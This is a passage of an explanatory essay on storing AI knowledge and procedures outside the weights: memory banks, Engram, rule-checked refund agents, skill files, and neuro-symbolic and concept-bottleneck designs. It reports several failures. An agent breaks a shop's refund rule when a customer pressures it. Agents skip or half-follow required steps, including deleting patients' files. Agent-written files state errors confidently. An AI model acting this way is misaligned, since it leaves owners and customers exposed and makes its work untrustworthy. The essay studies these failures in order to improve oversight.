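| Model | Common knowledge | Specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights, before adding memory | 45.9 | 34.1 |
| With the generic block, after more training | 47.9 | 35.7 |
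| With fetched blocks, after the same training | 48.7 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary model with 410 million weights | 52.3 | 40.9 |

Fetching the right blocks added 4.6 points on specific knowledge but only 0.8 on common knowledge, which fits the proposed division well. The effect was largest for rare facts. For the elements that appear least often in the training text, a model with 1.4 billion weights got 17% of the atomic numbers right without the bank and 83% with it.

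It is less clear that the base network stopped storing rare facts. With the generic block in place of the fetched ones, the version with 410 million weights scored 41.8 on specific knowledge, while an ordinary model with the same amount of training scored 41.1. The bank therefore seems to have added knowledge without removing much from the base network, although the generic block adds about 12% more weights, which could hide a small loss. For the elements, though, the model clearly relied mostly on the bank, because blocking the best-matching sixteenth of it reduced accuracy from 70% to 20%.

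Training the base network first also gave higher scores than starting it and the bank together, even with the same total amount of text. One would expect this if a network needs some general knowledge before it can make good use of a specialised memory. Pouransari and colleagues left improvements to the base network's reasoning for later work.

### Memory fetched by phrase

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that fetches numbers for short phrases instead of topics. An ordinary network may need several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one particular person. The researchers thought it wasteful to repeat this work each time, since the network could look up the result in a table.

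At each position in a text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three. A fixed formula converts each phrase into row numbers in large tables of vectors, which the network learned in training. Because a phrase may mean something else in context, or share a row with another phrase, the network then decides how much of the result to use:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the network's hidden state, k is a vector computed from the table's contents, and d is the number of entries in each. Both vectors are first scaled to a standard size. The function σ turns the result into a number α between 0 and 1, which multiplies the retrieved information. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, α can be close to 0.

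The main comparison used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many feed-forward parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The researchers replaced 17 of one model's 72 selectable experts with a table, keeping the total at 26.7 billion weights and the amount of processing about the same. The version with the table scored 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA (50.7 against 48.8), but only 0.2 points higher on PopQA. It scored 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems.

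Surprisingly, the memory table helped reasoning more than recall. The researchers think this is because the table does work that the early layers would otherwise do, which leaves more layers for everything else. The network's internal values at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the ordinary model. But the table can't replace processing. In smaller models, the best results came from giving it 20% to 25% of the weights that are inactive for any one token, and giving it much more made the model worse.

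Cheng and colleagues then switched off the table in a trained model. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension tests. Keeping 29% would give the 26.7-billion-weight model a TriviaQA score of about 15, while an ordinary model with 4.1 billion weights and similar processing per token scored 33.0. The network without its table therefore seems to recall much less than a network of that kind would normally memorise. This is clearer evidence of separation than most of the results for Co-LMLM with its store off.

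The contrast is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The network had never run without the table, so it may have failed partly because it could no longer recognise names. Guessing also earns points on multiple-choice reading tests but almost none on TriviaQA.

### Separate but still unreadable

People can't read the facts stored in either design. Apple's bank holds weights sorted by topic, and each row in Engram's table is a list of numbers. People could find the block of weights for the Napoleonic Wars, but they couldn't read in it that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio.

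Engram's table is organised by phrase rather than by fact. The phrase "of Napoleon" leads to the same rows whether the sentence is about his birthplace or his hat. Rewording "What was the birthplace of Napoleon?" as "Where was Napoleon born?" changes the phrases that end in his name, so Engram looks up different rows. Changing one row could therefore affect many facts about him while missing some questions about his birthplace.

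Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, nevertheless found a way to edit such a memory. Their program first has the model write several versions of the question. It then searches for a change to the retrieved information that makes the model answer "Genoa" to all of them, and spreads this change over the entries involved by minimising

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The matrix A records which entries each wording uses, B contains the changes needed, and row uⱼ of U is the change to entry j. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or frequent phrases, because other sentences are more likely to use them.

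Suppose one wording uses two entries, "of Napoleon" with a penalty of 0.4 and "birthplace of Napoleon" with a penalty of 0.1, and the change needed is 1. The best solution changes the first entry by about 0.19 and the second by about 0.74, for a total of 0.93. Most of this comes from the second entry, which fewer other sentences use.

After 2,000 edits to a model with this kind of memory, 99.5% of the edits succeeded on the original wording and 97.0% on new wordings. The score on unrelated questions fell from 86.8 to 85.2. When the model reasoned in writing about multi-step questions, it was nearly three times as accurate as with the best rival method. For about 2% of new wordings, the model used none of the changed entries, and these cases accounted for half of the failures on new wordings.

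These results are much better than those for editing ordinary weights, and they show that separate storage can make editing easier even when nobody can read what is stored. The soup robot's owner can change Anna's address but can't open the store to see what it is. The only way to review such a store before use would be to question the model. According to Cai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next already use related designs. *User as Engram* (2026) applies the idea to personal information, writing each fact about a user to its own memory address and leaving the shared weights unchanged.

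### Removing memorised material from ordinary weights

Even in an ordinary network, memorised material may be partly separate from reasoning. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights.

The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights change in a particular direction. Suppose changing the weights in one direction slightly affects all of 1,000 texts, with a curvature of 1 for each. Changing them in another direction strongly affects one memorised text, with a curvature of 50, and has no effect on the rest. The average curvature is 1 in the first direction but only 0.05 in the second. Directions with low average curvature are therefore more likely to matter only for particular texts.

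The researchers divided the weights in three layers into components and ranked them by estimated curvature. They kept the highest-ranked ones until these accounted for 60% of the total, and removed the rest. The model then kept these shares of its original scores:

| Ability | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
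| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Logical reasoning and reading barely declined, which agrees with the result of switching off Engram's table. Arithmetic declined more than factual recall. In one example, the edited model worked through a problem about sheep exactly as before, until it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had memorised sums or whether arithmetic needs precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. In either case, a calculator could do the arithmetic.

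After the edit, the model's factual accuracy hardly changed for some relations that are common in training text, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. This suggests that the weights already reflect the difference between common and rare knowledge, though only roughly. The model could still recall most facts, so the method is far from removing all facts from a network. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

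### Common facts that change

The experiments support fairly well the reply that common knowledge can stay in the model while rare facts move out. Models can reason about unfamiliar things if they have the right text, and extra memory helps most with rare facts. The support is weaker when models must choose what to look up, a task where memorised facts still give them a large advantage.

But how often a fact appears is a poor predictor of whether it will need to be changed. The name of the American president appears in millions of documents, and it can change every four years. A system that sorts knowledge by frequency will tend to leave such names in the network, along with the knowledge that countries have leaders. Lookup training is more promising here because it marks facts by kind rather than by frequency, although the annotation programs will still miss some mentions.

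The obvious next experiment is to train a much larger lookup model and test it on *SynthWorlds*, with one store for the real names and another for the invented ones. If the network kept its specific facts in the store, its scores should be almost the same with either set of names. The scores would also show whether a network that memorised few specific facts could still learn to reason well.

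## Procedures kept as written instructions and as code

To use a stored fact, a model only has to find it and read it correctly. A procedure also needs something to carry out its steps, and what developers can be sure of after editing a procedure depends on what carries it out. Developers store procedures outside the weights in three main forms: prose that a language model reads and follows, code that a computer executes, and logical rules that an inference engine uses to derive conclusions from facts.

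### Lowering a refund limit

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent refund up to $100 without asking a manager, and the owner wants to lower the limit to $50. In prose, the limit would be one sentence in a longer procedure. *trajectory-judge* (2026) contains a typical procedure for a shop's refund agent. Its eight steps include verifying who the customer is, looking up the order, refunding exactly the authorised amount and escalating the case if the customer isn't eligible. The owner could add the limit to such a list, or put it in a program or a rule:

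| Form | The limit after the edit | What the edit guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Ask a manager before refunding more than $50." | The model receives the new sentence |
| Code | `if amount > 50: ask_manager() else: pay()` | The computer compares every refund that reaches this line with 50 |
| Logical rule | `Deny(r) :- Refund(r, amount), amount > 50, not Approved(r).` | The engine reaches whatever verdict the rules imply for the facts it has |

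A written instruction gives the weakest guarantee, because the model can fail to recognise that the instruction applies, compare the two numbers incorrectly, or fail to act on the result. But written instructions can cover cases that nobody foresaw. If a customer asks for two refunds of $45 on the same order, a model may recognise an attempt to get around the limit, while the line of code will pay both refunds.

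Code gives a stronger guarantee, but only for refunds that reach that line with the right amount. If another part of the program handles lost parcels and has its own copy of the limit, that part will keep using 100. The duplicate entries for Napoleon's birthplace have the same problem.

A program sets out steps in order, while a logical rule states a condition that must hold whatever the steps are. Under the rule in the table, the shop denies refund r if the amount is over 50 and no approval is on record. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such rules in the language Datalog and check every important action just before the agent carries it out. The Datalog engine starts with the recorded facts, adds whatever the rules imply, and repeats this until nothing new follows. It always finishes, which an ordinary program may not, and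 the same facts always give the same verdict.

Rules are also good at following chains. Two of them are enough to work out who is above whom in a company, however many levels it has:

`Above(x, y) :- Manages(x, y).`

`Above(x, z) :- Manages(x, y), Above(y, z).`

Another rule could allow a refund if anyone above the clerk has approved it. After a reorganisation, the engine derives the whole chain again from the new facts, so it keeps no outdated conclusions, unlike the soup robot's saved note about the postbox. The drawback is that the engine treats anything it can't derive as false. If a manager approves a refund by telephone and nobody records the approval, the engine will deny the refund.

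### 98 percent compared with always

The numbers in this example are invented. Each month the shop gets 1,000 refund requests for more than $50 each. A model that reads the written instructions follows the limit 98% of the time, and the code always applies it. If all the amounts are correct, the model pays 20 refunds a month without approval and the code pays none.

Some amounts may be misleading, though. If an order is in pounds, the code may compare £45 with a limit of $50 and pay it, although £45 is worth more than $50. The model sees the same number but may notice the pound sign and ask a manager. Let e be the share of requests with a misleading amount, and c the share of those that the model notices. The expected number of wrong payments is then

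code: 1,000 × e

prose: 1,000 × [e(1 − c) + 0.02(1 − e)]

| | All amounts correct | 1% misleading | 5% misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Prose, if the model notices none | 20 | 30 | 69 |
| Prose, if the model notices half | 20 | 25 | 44 |

When 1% of the amounts are misleading, the code does better than the model no matter how many of them the model detects. When 5% are misleading, the model does better if it detects more than 38% of them. Code therefore suits a shop with clean records, but its advantage shrinks as the inputs get worse. This matters most when a neural network supplies the inputs.

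The code's errors here all have one cause, and converting currencies first would remove them. The model's lapses are scattered, so a customer may get past the limit by asking again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is nearly 10%. Lapses also add up over a long procedure. An agent that follows each of eight steps 98% of the time, independently, will complete all eight about 85% of the time.

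In practice, 98% is optimistic. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports a score of about 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on customer-service tasks when the company's rules were only in the prompt. The customers in these tests were honest, and typical failures were procedural, such as issuing a refund before verifying the customer's identity. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a less honest customer, who demands a refund to a PayPal account and threatens to complain. The shop allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke this rule even though it was in the prompt. When a formal check of the same rule was added, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

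### Putting a check around the model

A shop can use both, with a model to talk to customers and code or rules to check the model's attempted actions. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example in which a customer who paid with a gift card wants $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. Before the refund goes through, a program checks the request against the order's payment history and returns it to the model for revision. The model explains the rule, the customer accepts, and the model resubmits the request with the refund going to the gift card.

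Palumbo and colleagues tested their rules in simulated customer service with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On airline tasks, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, and the rate of succeeding in all four attempts rose from 58.0% to 67.3%. On retail tasks, the average success rate rose only slightly, from 86.3% to 87.4%. Gemini did slightly worse on airline tasks with the rules. The checks typically took less than a millisecond. A blocked agent gets an explanation and can try again, which is probably why blocking actions led to more successes overall.

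Palumbo and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the rules express what the owner wants, the facts are accurate and every relevant action passes through the check. For example, a check on payments would not stop the agent from promising a customer $80 that it cannot pay.

Code and rules also allow the owner to test an edit on old cases. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes a refund agent that handled 200 simulated requests and proposed 847 actions. The system allowed 423, denied 312 and passed 112 to a person. When the researchers replayed the record with the limit raised from $500 to $1,000, 89 of the 312 denials became approvals. Such a replay shows which recorded actions would get a different verdict, but not what the agent would have done next. Testing an edit to written instructions requires running the model again, and the second run may differ from the first for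 reasons unrelated to the edit.

Someone still has to translate the company's prose into code. *interwhen* (2026) uses a language model for this, and requires that the code agree with the rule on every possible input and that every rule have some code that checks it. Such a translation is feasible for a refund limit but much harder for an instruction such as "prioritize customer satisfaction". Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit in *Code as Agent Harness*. They favour code because a computer can execute it, people can inspect it and it keeps a record of progress, but they point out that code does not replace perception or human intentions.

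### Voyager's library of programs

An agent can also write its own procedures in code. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent of this kind for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program to do it. If the program fails, GPT-4 receives the error message and revises the code. In one case it tried to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in the game, so it changed the program to make a wooden axe.

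A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the system stores the program in a library, along with a vector representing a short description of what the program does. If the task is still incomplete after four rounds, GPT-4 moves on to another. For each new task, the system finds the five programs whose descriptions fit best, and GPT-4 can use them as parts of a new program, while its weights stay fixed throughout.

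To test the library, the researchers put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. They counted how many rounds of prompting it needed, up to 50, and made three attempts at each task:

| Task | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 rounds (3 of 3 succeeded) | 36 rounds (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
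| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

Another agent, AutoGPT, failed all four tasks on its own but completed three of them at least once with Voyager's library. Three attempts are too few for precise estimates, but the result shows that one agent can use procedures that another wrote, without retraining.

Anyone can read Voyager's programs, but they don't contain everything the agent knows, because GPT-4 had already learned a lot about Minecraft from its training text. The programs also depend on ready-made commands such as `mineBlock` to control movement, and robots rarely have commands that reliable.

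### Skill files

Since late 2025, many developers have stored agents' procedures as folders of prose, often with some code attached. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format in October, and it became an open standard in December. Other companies adopted it quickly, and OpenAI had added it to the documentation for its coding agent, Codex, by December 20 (Willison, 2025). Anthropic calls each folder a "skill", but "skill file" is less confusing.

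The main file begins with a name and a short description. At the start of a job, the model receives only these two items for each installed skill file. If a skill file looks relevant, the model opens the full instructions, which may point to further files. Anthropic's example skill file for PDF documents has a separate file of advice on filling in forms, and includes a short program that lists all the fields in a form. Anthropic recommends programs for work that needs "the deterministic reliability that only code can provide". A single skill file can therefore combine written instructions, which the model may not follow, with code that does the same thing every time the model runs it.

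Zhou and colleagues argue that such files make agents more consistent, because a model without them often works out a long procedure from scratch each time. The files are also easy to write. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* mentions product managers and analysts who write their own, and notes that ordinary version control can record every change to the files.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2 million skill files in spring 2026, up from 37,000 in January. It removed duplicates only within each source, so the number of distinct files is probably lower.

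### Whether skill files help

Li and colleagues tested agents on 87 tasks, with and without skill files that people had written or selected for them. The tests covered 18 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. With the files, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, compared with 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. This pattern makes sense if the files mainly supply procedures that rarely appear in models' training data.

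The average overstates the benefit for ordinary tasks, because Li and colleagues left out candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. They also did not test whether the same amount of other text would have helped.

Compact skill files raised the pass rate by 19.0 points and standard-length ones by 21.5, but comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. Agents did worse with skill files on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because a file prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

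The results for files that agents wrote themselves are more worrying for anyone who expects AI to fill symbolic stores. In three combinations, agents that wrote skill files before trying a task did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no files. They wasted some effort on files they never opened, and other files contained confidently stated mistakes. Voyager avoided much of this problem by saving a program only after it had worked.

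Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested 84 of the same tasks under more realistic conditions, using a collection of 34,198 skill files. Claude Opus 4.6 had these pass rates:

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The right files, with an instruction to read them all | 55.4% |
| The right files, to read or not | 51.2% |
| The right files among distracting ones | 43.5% |
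| A search of the whole collection, including the right files | 40.1% |
| The same search, with the right files removed | 38.4% |
| No skill files | 35.4% |

When the agent had the right files and could choose which to open, it opened all of them in only 49% of its runs. In the hardest setting, two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse than with no files.

The two groups disagree about what the original files contain. Li and colleagues required them to hold general expertise and never the solution to a particular task. Liu and colleagues object that some files come close to giving the solution. For a task about counting flood days at river stations, the three files together supply the service to query, the address of the flood thresholds and code for the counting. If that is typical, much of the 16.6-point gain comes from instructions that fit the task unusually well. A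 shop with one well-defined refund procedure can write instructions that fit just as well, but the gain should be far smaller for a general assistant that relies on other people's files. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a test of the same contrast for agents that also keep memories of earlier work, but has no results yet.

### When agents ignore their instructions

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, separated failing to open a skill file from failing to follow it. They gave eight models 177 tasks and scored only requirements that a strong model would not have met without the file. This makes the test unusually relevant to faithfulness, because a model gets no credit for doing what its weights would have led it to do anyway. The score for each run is

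score = g × (0.7C + 0.3B)

where g is 1 if the agent opened the right file and 0 if it did not. C is the share of required steps it carried out, and B is the share of prohibitions it respected, both weighted by importance. An agent that opened the file, carried out 60% of the steps and respected 70% of the prohibitions would score 0.42 + 0.21 = 0.63.

GPT-5.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code had the best average, 0.613. Even after opening the right file, no model carried out more than 63.8% of the required steps on average. In Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 opened the right file only about a third of the time, but once they had, they followed it as well as the best models, or nearly as well. Putting the full instructions in the prompt made models more likely to use them but hardly improved how well the models followed them.

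Following half of a procedure can be worse than having none. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which the agent opened the file with runs on the same tasks without any files. Where the score was below about 0.5, the agent completed less of the task than it did without the file. An agent that half-follows a file may commit to a tool or format and then fail to use it properly.

Wording matters too, even when it leaves the meaning unchanged. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. The rule required a short comment in every function that the agent added or changed, and they worded it in four ways. These are the percentages of sessions in which the agent put the comment in every such function:

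| Wording | claude-opus-5 | claude-sonnet-5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment …" | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 |
| "If you add or modify a function, add …" | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 |
| "Never add or modify a function without …" | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 |

All four sentences require the same thing, and a person would read them that way. For claude-sonnet-5, replacing an instruction with an equivalent prohibition reduced compliance from 71.6% to 17.3%, which is clear evidence against faithfulness. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence in each style, so the exact wording may matter more than the style. They advise developers to avoid conditional phrasing, but many procedures are conditional by nature, such as the shop's limit, which applies only to refunds over $50.

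*SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines instructions that depend on one another. One skill file, for clinical notes, requires the agent to delete the patients' files once the work is done. The agent finished the visible part of the task but left `note.txt` and `summary.json` on the disk. Across 86 tests, six models broke such requirements in 35% to 70% of cases. The researchers chose cases where mistakes were likely and serious, so these are not rates for everyday use.

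The researchers also asked whether the instructions were at fault. Three people read the instruction files for 12 of the failures and found none of the files ambiguous. When the researchers rewrote the files to make the important conditions stand out, violations fell from 11 of the 12 cases to 5. Better writing helped a good deal, but a check in code is probably the best way to handle the remaining failures. It could look for leftover files before the agent reports that it has finished.

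### Building whole systems through reviewed changes

If procedures are safer in code, developers might try to put nearly everything in code. Segerie and Gédéon proposed this in a 2024 forum essay and called it "constructability". Language models would write an AI system as ordinary code and improve it through pull requests, which are proposed changes that reviewers examine before anyone adds them to the program. Unlike a step of ordinary training, each pull request would change a specific part of the system for a stated reason. Where plain code is too hard to write, the system could use small neural networks for narrow tasks.

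They compare the idea with Voyager, but would have people review the whole library before releasing the agent, and would not let the agent learn afterwards. Their main evidence that plain code can achieve a lot is the chess program Stockfish, whose rating rose from 2748 to 3528 between versions 1 and 10 while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines. Later versions of Stockfish adopted a neural network to judge positions, which weakens the example.

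Segerie and Gédéon say the main open question is whether a system made of separate, explainable parts can match a large network at tasks such as Go or writing text. They suggest that the amount of code might be manageable. A person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, these would take 100 million lines, about as many as Apple's macOS. But at ten seconds a line, one reviewer working ordinary hours would need about 140 years to read them. Large teams maintain programs of that size, though no single person understands a whole program.

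Their prototype is much smaller and recognises one class of flower in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Small networks detect petals, disks (the centre of a flower), leaves and stems. Another network combines petals and disks into a flower head, and a last one combines the flower head, leaf and stem to classify the picture. On a test where half the pictures showed the flower, the system was right 76% of the time. A single network with about 1,000 weights, trained in the usual way, was right 92% of the time.

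The readable version therefore made three times as many errors. It was also no faster to build, because the models meant to sort the training images into petals, leaves and so on were unreliable, and the researchers had to sort the images by hand. Each part had fewer than 1,000 weights, but together they had nearly twice as many as the single network, so a shortage of weights does not explain the extra errors.

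More encouragingly, Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal detector with another, trained separately on slightly different data, without noticeably reducing accuracy or having to retrain anything else. This was an easy edit, because the new detector had the same job as the old one. Testing the parts separately also showed them that the disk detector was wrong about a particular image while the petal detector was right. The prototype is therefore readable in a limited sense. People know what each part is for and can check whether it works, but they still can't tell from the petal detector's weights how it recognizes a petal.

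### Who else can edit the store

If the owner of a store of procedures can easily edit it, other people may be able to as well. A careless colleague or an intruder could raise the refund limit to $5,000 as easily as the owner lowered it to $50. Such a change is harder to notice than an edit to a network's weights, which often causes odd behaviour elsewhere. But a readable store is easier to check once someone suspects a problem, because a program can compare it with the last approved copy and list every difference.

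Comparing a procedure's written instructions with its code is useful only if people know which copy to trust. A store should therefore record where each entry came from, who changed it, when and why. Version control does this for prose and code, and a database can keep the same information with each fact. For important entries, such as a payment limit, a second person can review each change before it takes effect, using a replay of old cases to see what the change would do.

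Anthropic advises people to install skill files only from sources they trust, and to audit any others by reading everything in the folder, especially code and instructions to connect to outside networks. Reading everything is practical for most skills. Li and colleagues found that the main file typically has about 1,200 tokens, which takes a few minutes to read, though the largest folder was over 1.6 gigabytes.

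An agent that writes to its own store may save something false that it has read, so false entries can also get in without anyone editing the store directly. If each entry records its source and whether a person or an agent wrote it, reviewers can start with the entries that no person has checked.

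## Joining neural perception to symbolic rules

Rules and code can act only on the symbols they receive. The shop's program received refund amounts as numbers, but a robot with the rule "If a car is coming, then wait" receives camera images, which no rule can match directly. Engineers therefore often put a neural network in front of the rules to turn images into symbols such as "car coming". Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, write this design as

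y = g(x, f(z))

Here z is a raw signal, such as an image, and f is the network that turns it into symbols. The rules, g, combine these symbols with x, the facts that are already symbolic, to produce the output y. For the soup robot, z might be the view across Mill Lane, f(z) the symbol "car coming", x Anna's address, and y the decision to wait. In a medical version, a network estimates from a scan how likely a tumour is, and rules combine the estimate with the patient's history, symptoms and laboratory results.

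People can read g and x but not f. The rules can still catch some of the network's mistakes. Bougzime and colleagues describe a car whose network wrongly detects a stop sign in the middle of a motorway. A rule about where stop signs belong flags the detection, and the network processes the scene again. The same rule would accept a false detection at a junction, because it can reject only implausible detections.

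### Procedures as rules in ACT-R and Soar

Researchers who model human thinking have used a similar division for decades. *Enabling High-Level Machine Reasoning with Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (Oltramari, 2023) describes one example, ACT-R, which has separate modules for memory, perception and movement. Each module passes small amounts of information through a buffer to a central procedural module, which consists of if-then rules. At each step, this module finds the rules whose conditions match the buffers and chooses one using their utilities, which are numbers that estimate how useful each rule is. A rule for repairing cars might be "if the engine holds compression well and the fuel system works, then check the spark plugs." Soar has a similar layout and also uses if-then rules for its procedures.

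ACT-R and Soar store their procedures as readable symbols, unlike the abilities that psychologists often call procedural. When several rules match at once, ACT-R chooses among them by their utilities, so the rules alone don't determine what it will do. Standard ACT-R also needs another program to turn sights and sounds into symbols first. Oltramari proposes attaching a neural network to do this, which would let ACT-R work from images but make its readable rules depend on a network that people can't read.

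### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "hot", and then works out its answer from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2020 paper by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, made the design well known. The design's defining feature, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), is that the answer depends on the input only through the predicted concepts, or y = g(f(z)) in the notation above. Here g is usually a simple learned formula, and training requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the right answer.

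Suppose the soup robot has to decide whether a cup needs a cardboard sleeve. Its network predicts two concepts from a camera image, "hot" and "paper cup", and the robot adds a sleeve if both are true. The robot leaves a steaming paper cup without a sleeve. The owner checks the predictions, finds "hot" at 0.1 and changes it to 1, and the robot then adds a sleeve. This shows that the error was in the network's prediction of "hot", not in the rule. An ordinary network would have no value labelled "hot" for the owner to change.

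### Leakage

Now suppose the designers left out "paper cup", so the robot can use only "hot". Out of 100 cups, 50 hold cold soup, 30 are paper cups of hot soup and 20 are china cups of hot soup. Only the 30 hot paper cups need a sleeve. Even if the robot identified every hot soup correctly, its best policy would be to put a sleeve on every hot cup, which would be right for 80 of the 100 cups.

But the network's output for "hot" is a number between 0 and 1, and training that rewards correct answers may lead it to use the number like this:

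| Cup | Value of "hot" | Sleeve (if the value is above 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cold soup | 0.05 | No |
| Hot soup in china | 0.83 | No |
| Hot soup in paper | 0.97 | Yes |

The robot is now right every time. The concept "hot" also looks perfectly accurate when checked, since every hot soup scores above 0.5 and every cold one below. But the value of "hot" now carries information about the cup as well as the soup's temperature, which researchers call leakage.

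Leakage interferes with corrections. If the owner sees 0.83 for a china cup of scalding soup and correctly changes it to 1, the robot will wrongly put a sleeve on the china. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that corrections can reduce the accuracy of leaky models. It measures leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible with the true concepts. For the robot, this is 20 percentage points. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives another example, in which a model that sorts photographs by sex encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

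*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, measured as how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. A version that represents each concept by a vector scored 0.098, and one that represents it by a probability distribution scored 0.108. The fourth design scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the answer depends on the concepts. The scores come from a single training run per design, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

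*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. The robot's 0.83 and 0.97 would both become "yes", and its accuracy would fall back to 80%. Some leakage can remain, because the network could report hot soup in china as "not hot", but anyone who checked the concept would see that error.

Adding "paper cup" to the concepts would be better, but designers have to notice the missing concept and label it in the training images. Some designs instead let information from the image reach the answer without passing through the concepts. This raises accuracy, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that preventing it can lower accuracy substantially. But the concepts then explain only part of the answer, much as Drexler's commenter predicted.

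### Right answers from wrong symbols

In the leaky robot, "hot" still roughly means hot. But a network can attach a symbol to the wrong thing altogether and still produce the right answers. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. It can happen when training checks only the final answers, which is common because labelling every concept is expensive.

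Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A network sees pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and must read each one as a number from 0 to 4. A fixed rule then adds two readings together. The training data consist of four pairs of pictures with their correct sums:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

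Nobody tells the network which picture shows which digit. The first sum forces it to read the picture of 0 correctly, since no other number gives 0 when added to itself, and the second sum then settles the picture of 1. The picture of 2 is harder. If the network reads it as 0 or 1, the picture of 4 would have to be 6 or 5, which are not available. Reading it as 2, 3 or 4 works:

| | Correct reading | Wrong reading A | Wrong reading B |
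|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Picture of 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Picture of 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum for 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum for 2 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum for 3 and 4 (not in training) | 7 | 5 | 3 |

All three readings give the right answer to every training sum, so training does not favor the correct one. More examples of the same four sums would not help. The mistake appears only with a new sum, such as 3 + 4.

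Adding that sum to the training data or labeling the picture of a 2 would rule out both wrong readings. Requiring a different number for each digit would also rule them out, because reading A uses 3 twice and reading B uses 1 for both the picture of 1 and the picture of 3.

Extra rules help only if they distinguish the symbols that the system confuses. Marconato and colleagues discuss a system trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and suggest also teaching it the products, 20 and 6. A system that swaps 4 and 5 still gets both 9 and 20, because order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication. This contradicts their claim that only the correct reading fits once the products are added.

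### A sensible edit with a dangerous result

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes a more serious case. A self-driving car has a rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its neural network classifies pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so its driving record shows no mistakes, but when it stops for a pedestrian, its log lists "red light" as the reason.

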